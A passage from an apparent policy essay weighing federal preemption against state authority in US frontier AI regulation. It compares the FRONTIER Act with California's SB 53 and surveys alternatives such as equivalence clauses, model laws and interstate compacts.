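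Federal law can also be stricter than the state laws it replaces. California's heaviest duties depend on a $500 million revenue test. The FRONTIER Act instead uses three years of figures, and its "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending would face the federal duties for large developers but not California's heaviest ones. Large developers would also need a yearly independent audit, which California does not require.

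### The case for state authority

States have acted while Congress has not, and every federal text since the first state frontier AI laws has either borrowed from them or tried to remove them. CSIS describes the states as laboratories whose laws could serve as a blueprint. Defenders of preemption can reply that the state laws are no longer needed once Congress adopts the blueprint. But Congress may be just as slow to correct its own law, and if that law barred stricter state rules, the states could not make up for its flaws in the meantime.

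The FRONTIER Act shows how a ceiling can become outdated. The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold for computing power but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the federal duties. States might be able to require safety frameworks for them, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. States would have more trouble requiring incident reports, because the part of section 9 on those reports refers to any AI model. Letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too would solve much of this problem.

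Enforcement is the other concern, because a federal administration might not want to sue a company it favours. States could then sue instead, and the bill partly allows this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. But once the US attorney general sues, a state cannot start its own case over the same violations, and any case it has already brought must pause. The state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement approved by a court might therefore end a tougher state case. Congress could let states object to such a settlement before a judge approves it.

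These arguments support different answers for different rules. A federal ceiling is easiest to defend for frontier-model frameworks, audits and incident reports, because each company uses one process for the whole country and officials would learn little from comparing states. Even then, the federal duties should start before the state ones end. Hiring rules are better left to the states, perhaps above a federal minimum, because applicants and employers are mostly local and officials can measure the results. The same is true of rules for companion chatbots, because companies can handle most differences between states with a notice or a local version. For driverless vehicles, a national test of driving skill makes sense once one exists, but states and cities should still set traffic rules.

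### Alternatives to preemption

States can reduce duplicate work without giving up their authority. The options differ in how much each state has to trust the others:

| Tool | How it works | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | A state accepts compliance with another law that is at least as strict | SB 53's provision on federal incident reports | Somebody has to judge whether the laws are equivalent |
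| Model law | Experts write one text and each state decides whether to pass it | The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 states | States often amend the text |
| Interstate compact | States sign a binding agreement with one another | A nurse licence that is valid in most states | Slow to negotiate and to change |
| Mutual recognition | A state accepts a product that is legal in the state it comes from | Trade in many goods within the EU | Companies may settle in the most lenient state |

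An equivalence clause suits frontier reporting best. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead of California's. New York and Illinois could accept California's reports in the same way. Each state could withdraw its acceptance if another weakened its law, so none would have to trust the others to keep their laws strong.

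A model law works well for definitions, such as what counts as a critical safety incident. The national association of insurance regulators took a similar approach in 2023, when it wrote a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that more than 20 states have adopted.

Compacts make more sense for driverless trucks, which travel through a few states on fixed routes. Arizona, New Mexico and Texas could agree on one application and share their reports of stuck vehicles. Because a compact is a contract, a new governor could not change its terms alone. Truck companies could therefore rely on those terms, but the states would have trouble updating them for a technology that changes every few months. Some compacts also need the consent of Congress, mainly those that increase the states' power and reduce the federal government's.

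Full mutual recognition would go too far for safety permits. If California had to accept every vehicle that Arizona allows, companies could avoid California's safety review by registering in Arizona. A state can accept evidence from another state without accepting that state's permits, as California does when it counts test miles that trucks drive elsewhere.

Congress can also reward states for agreeing with one another. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures valid across the country, but it lets a state replace the federal rule by adopting the standard text of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. A federal AI law could similarly set a default form for incident reports, and let states that adopt a common definition receive the reports directly and enforce the reporting duty themselves.
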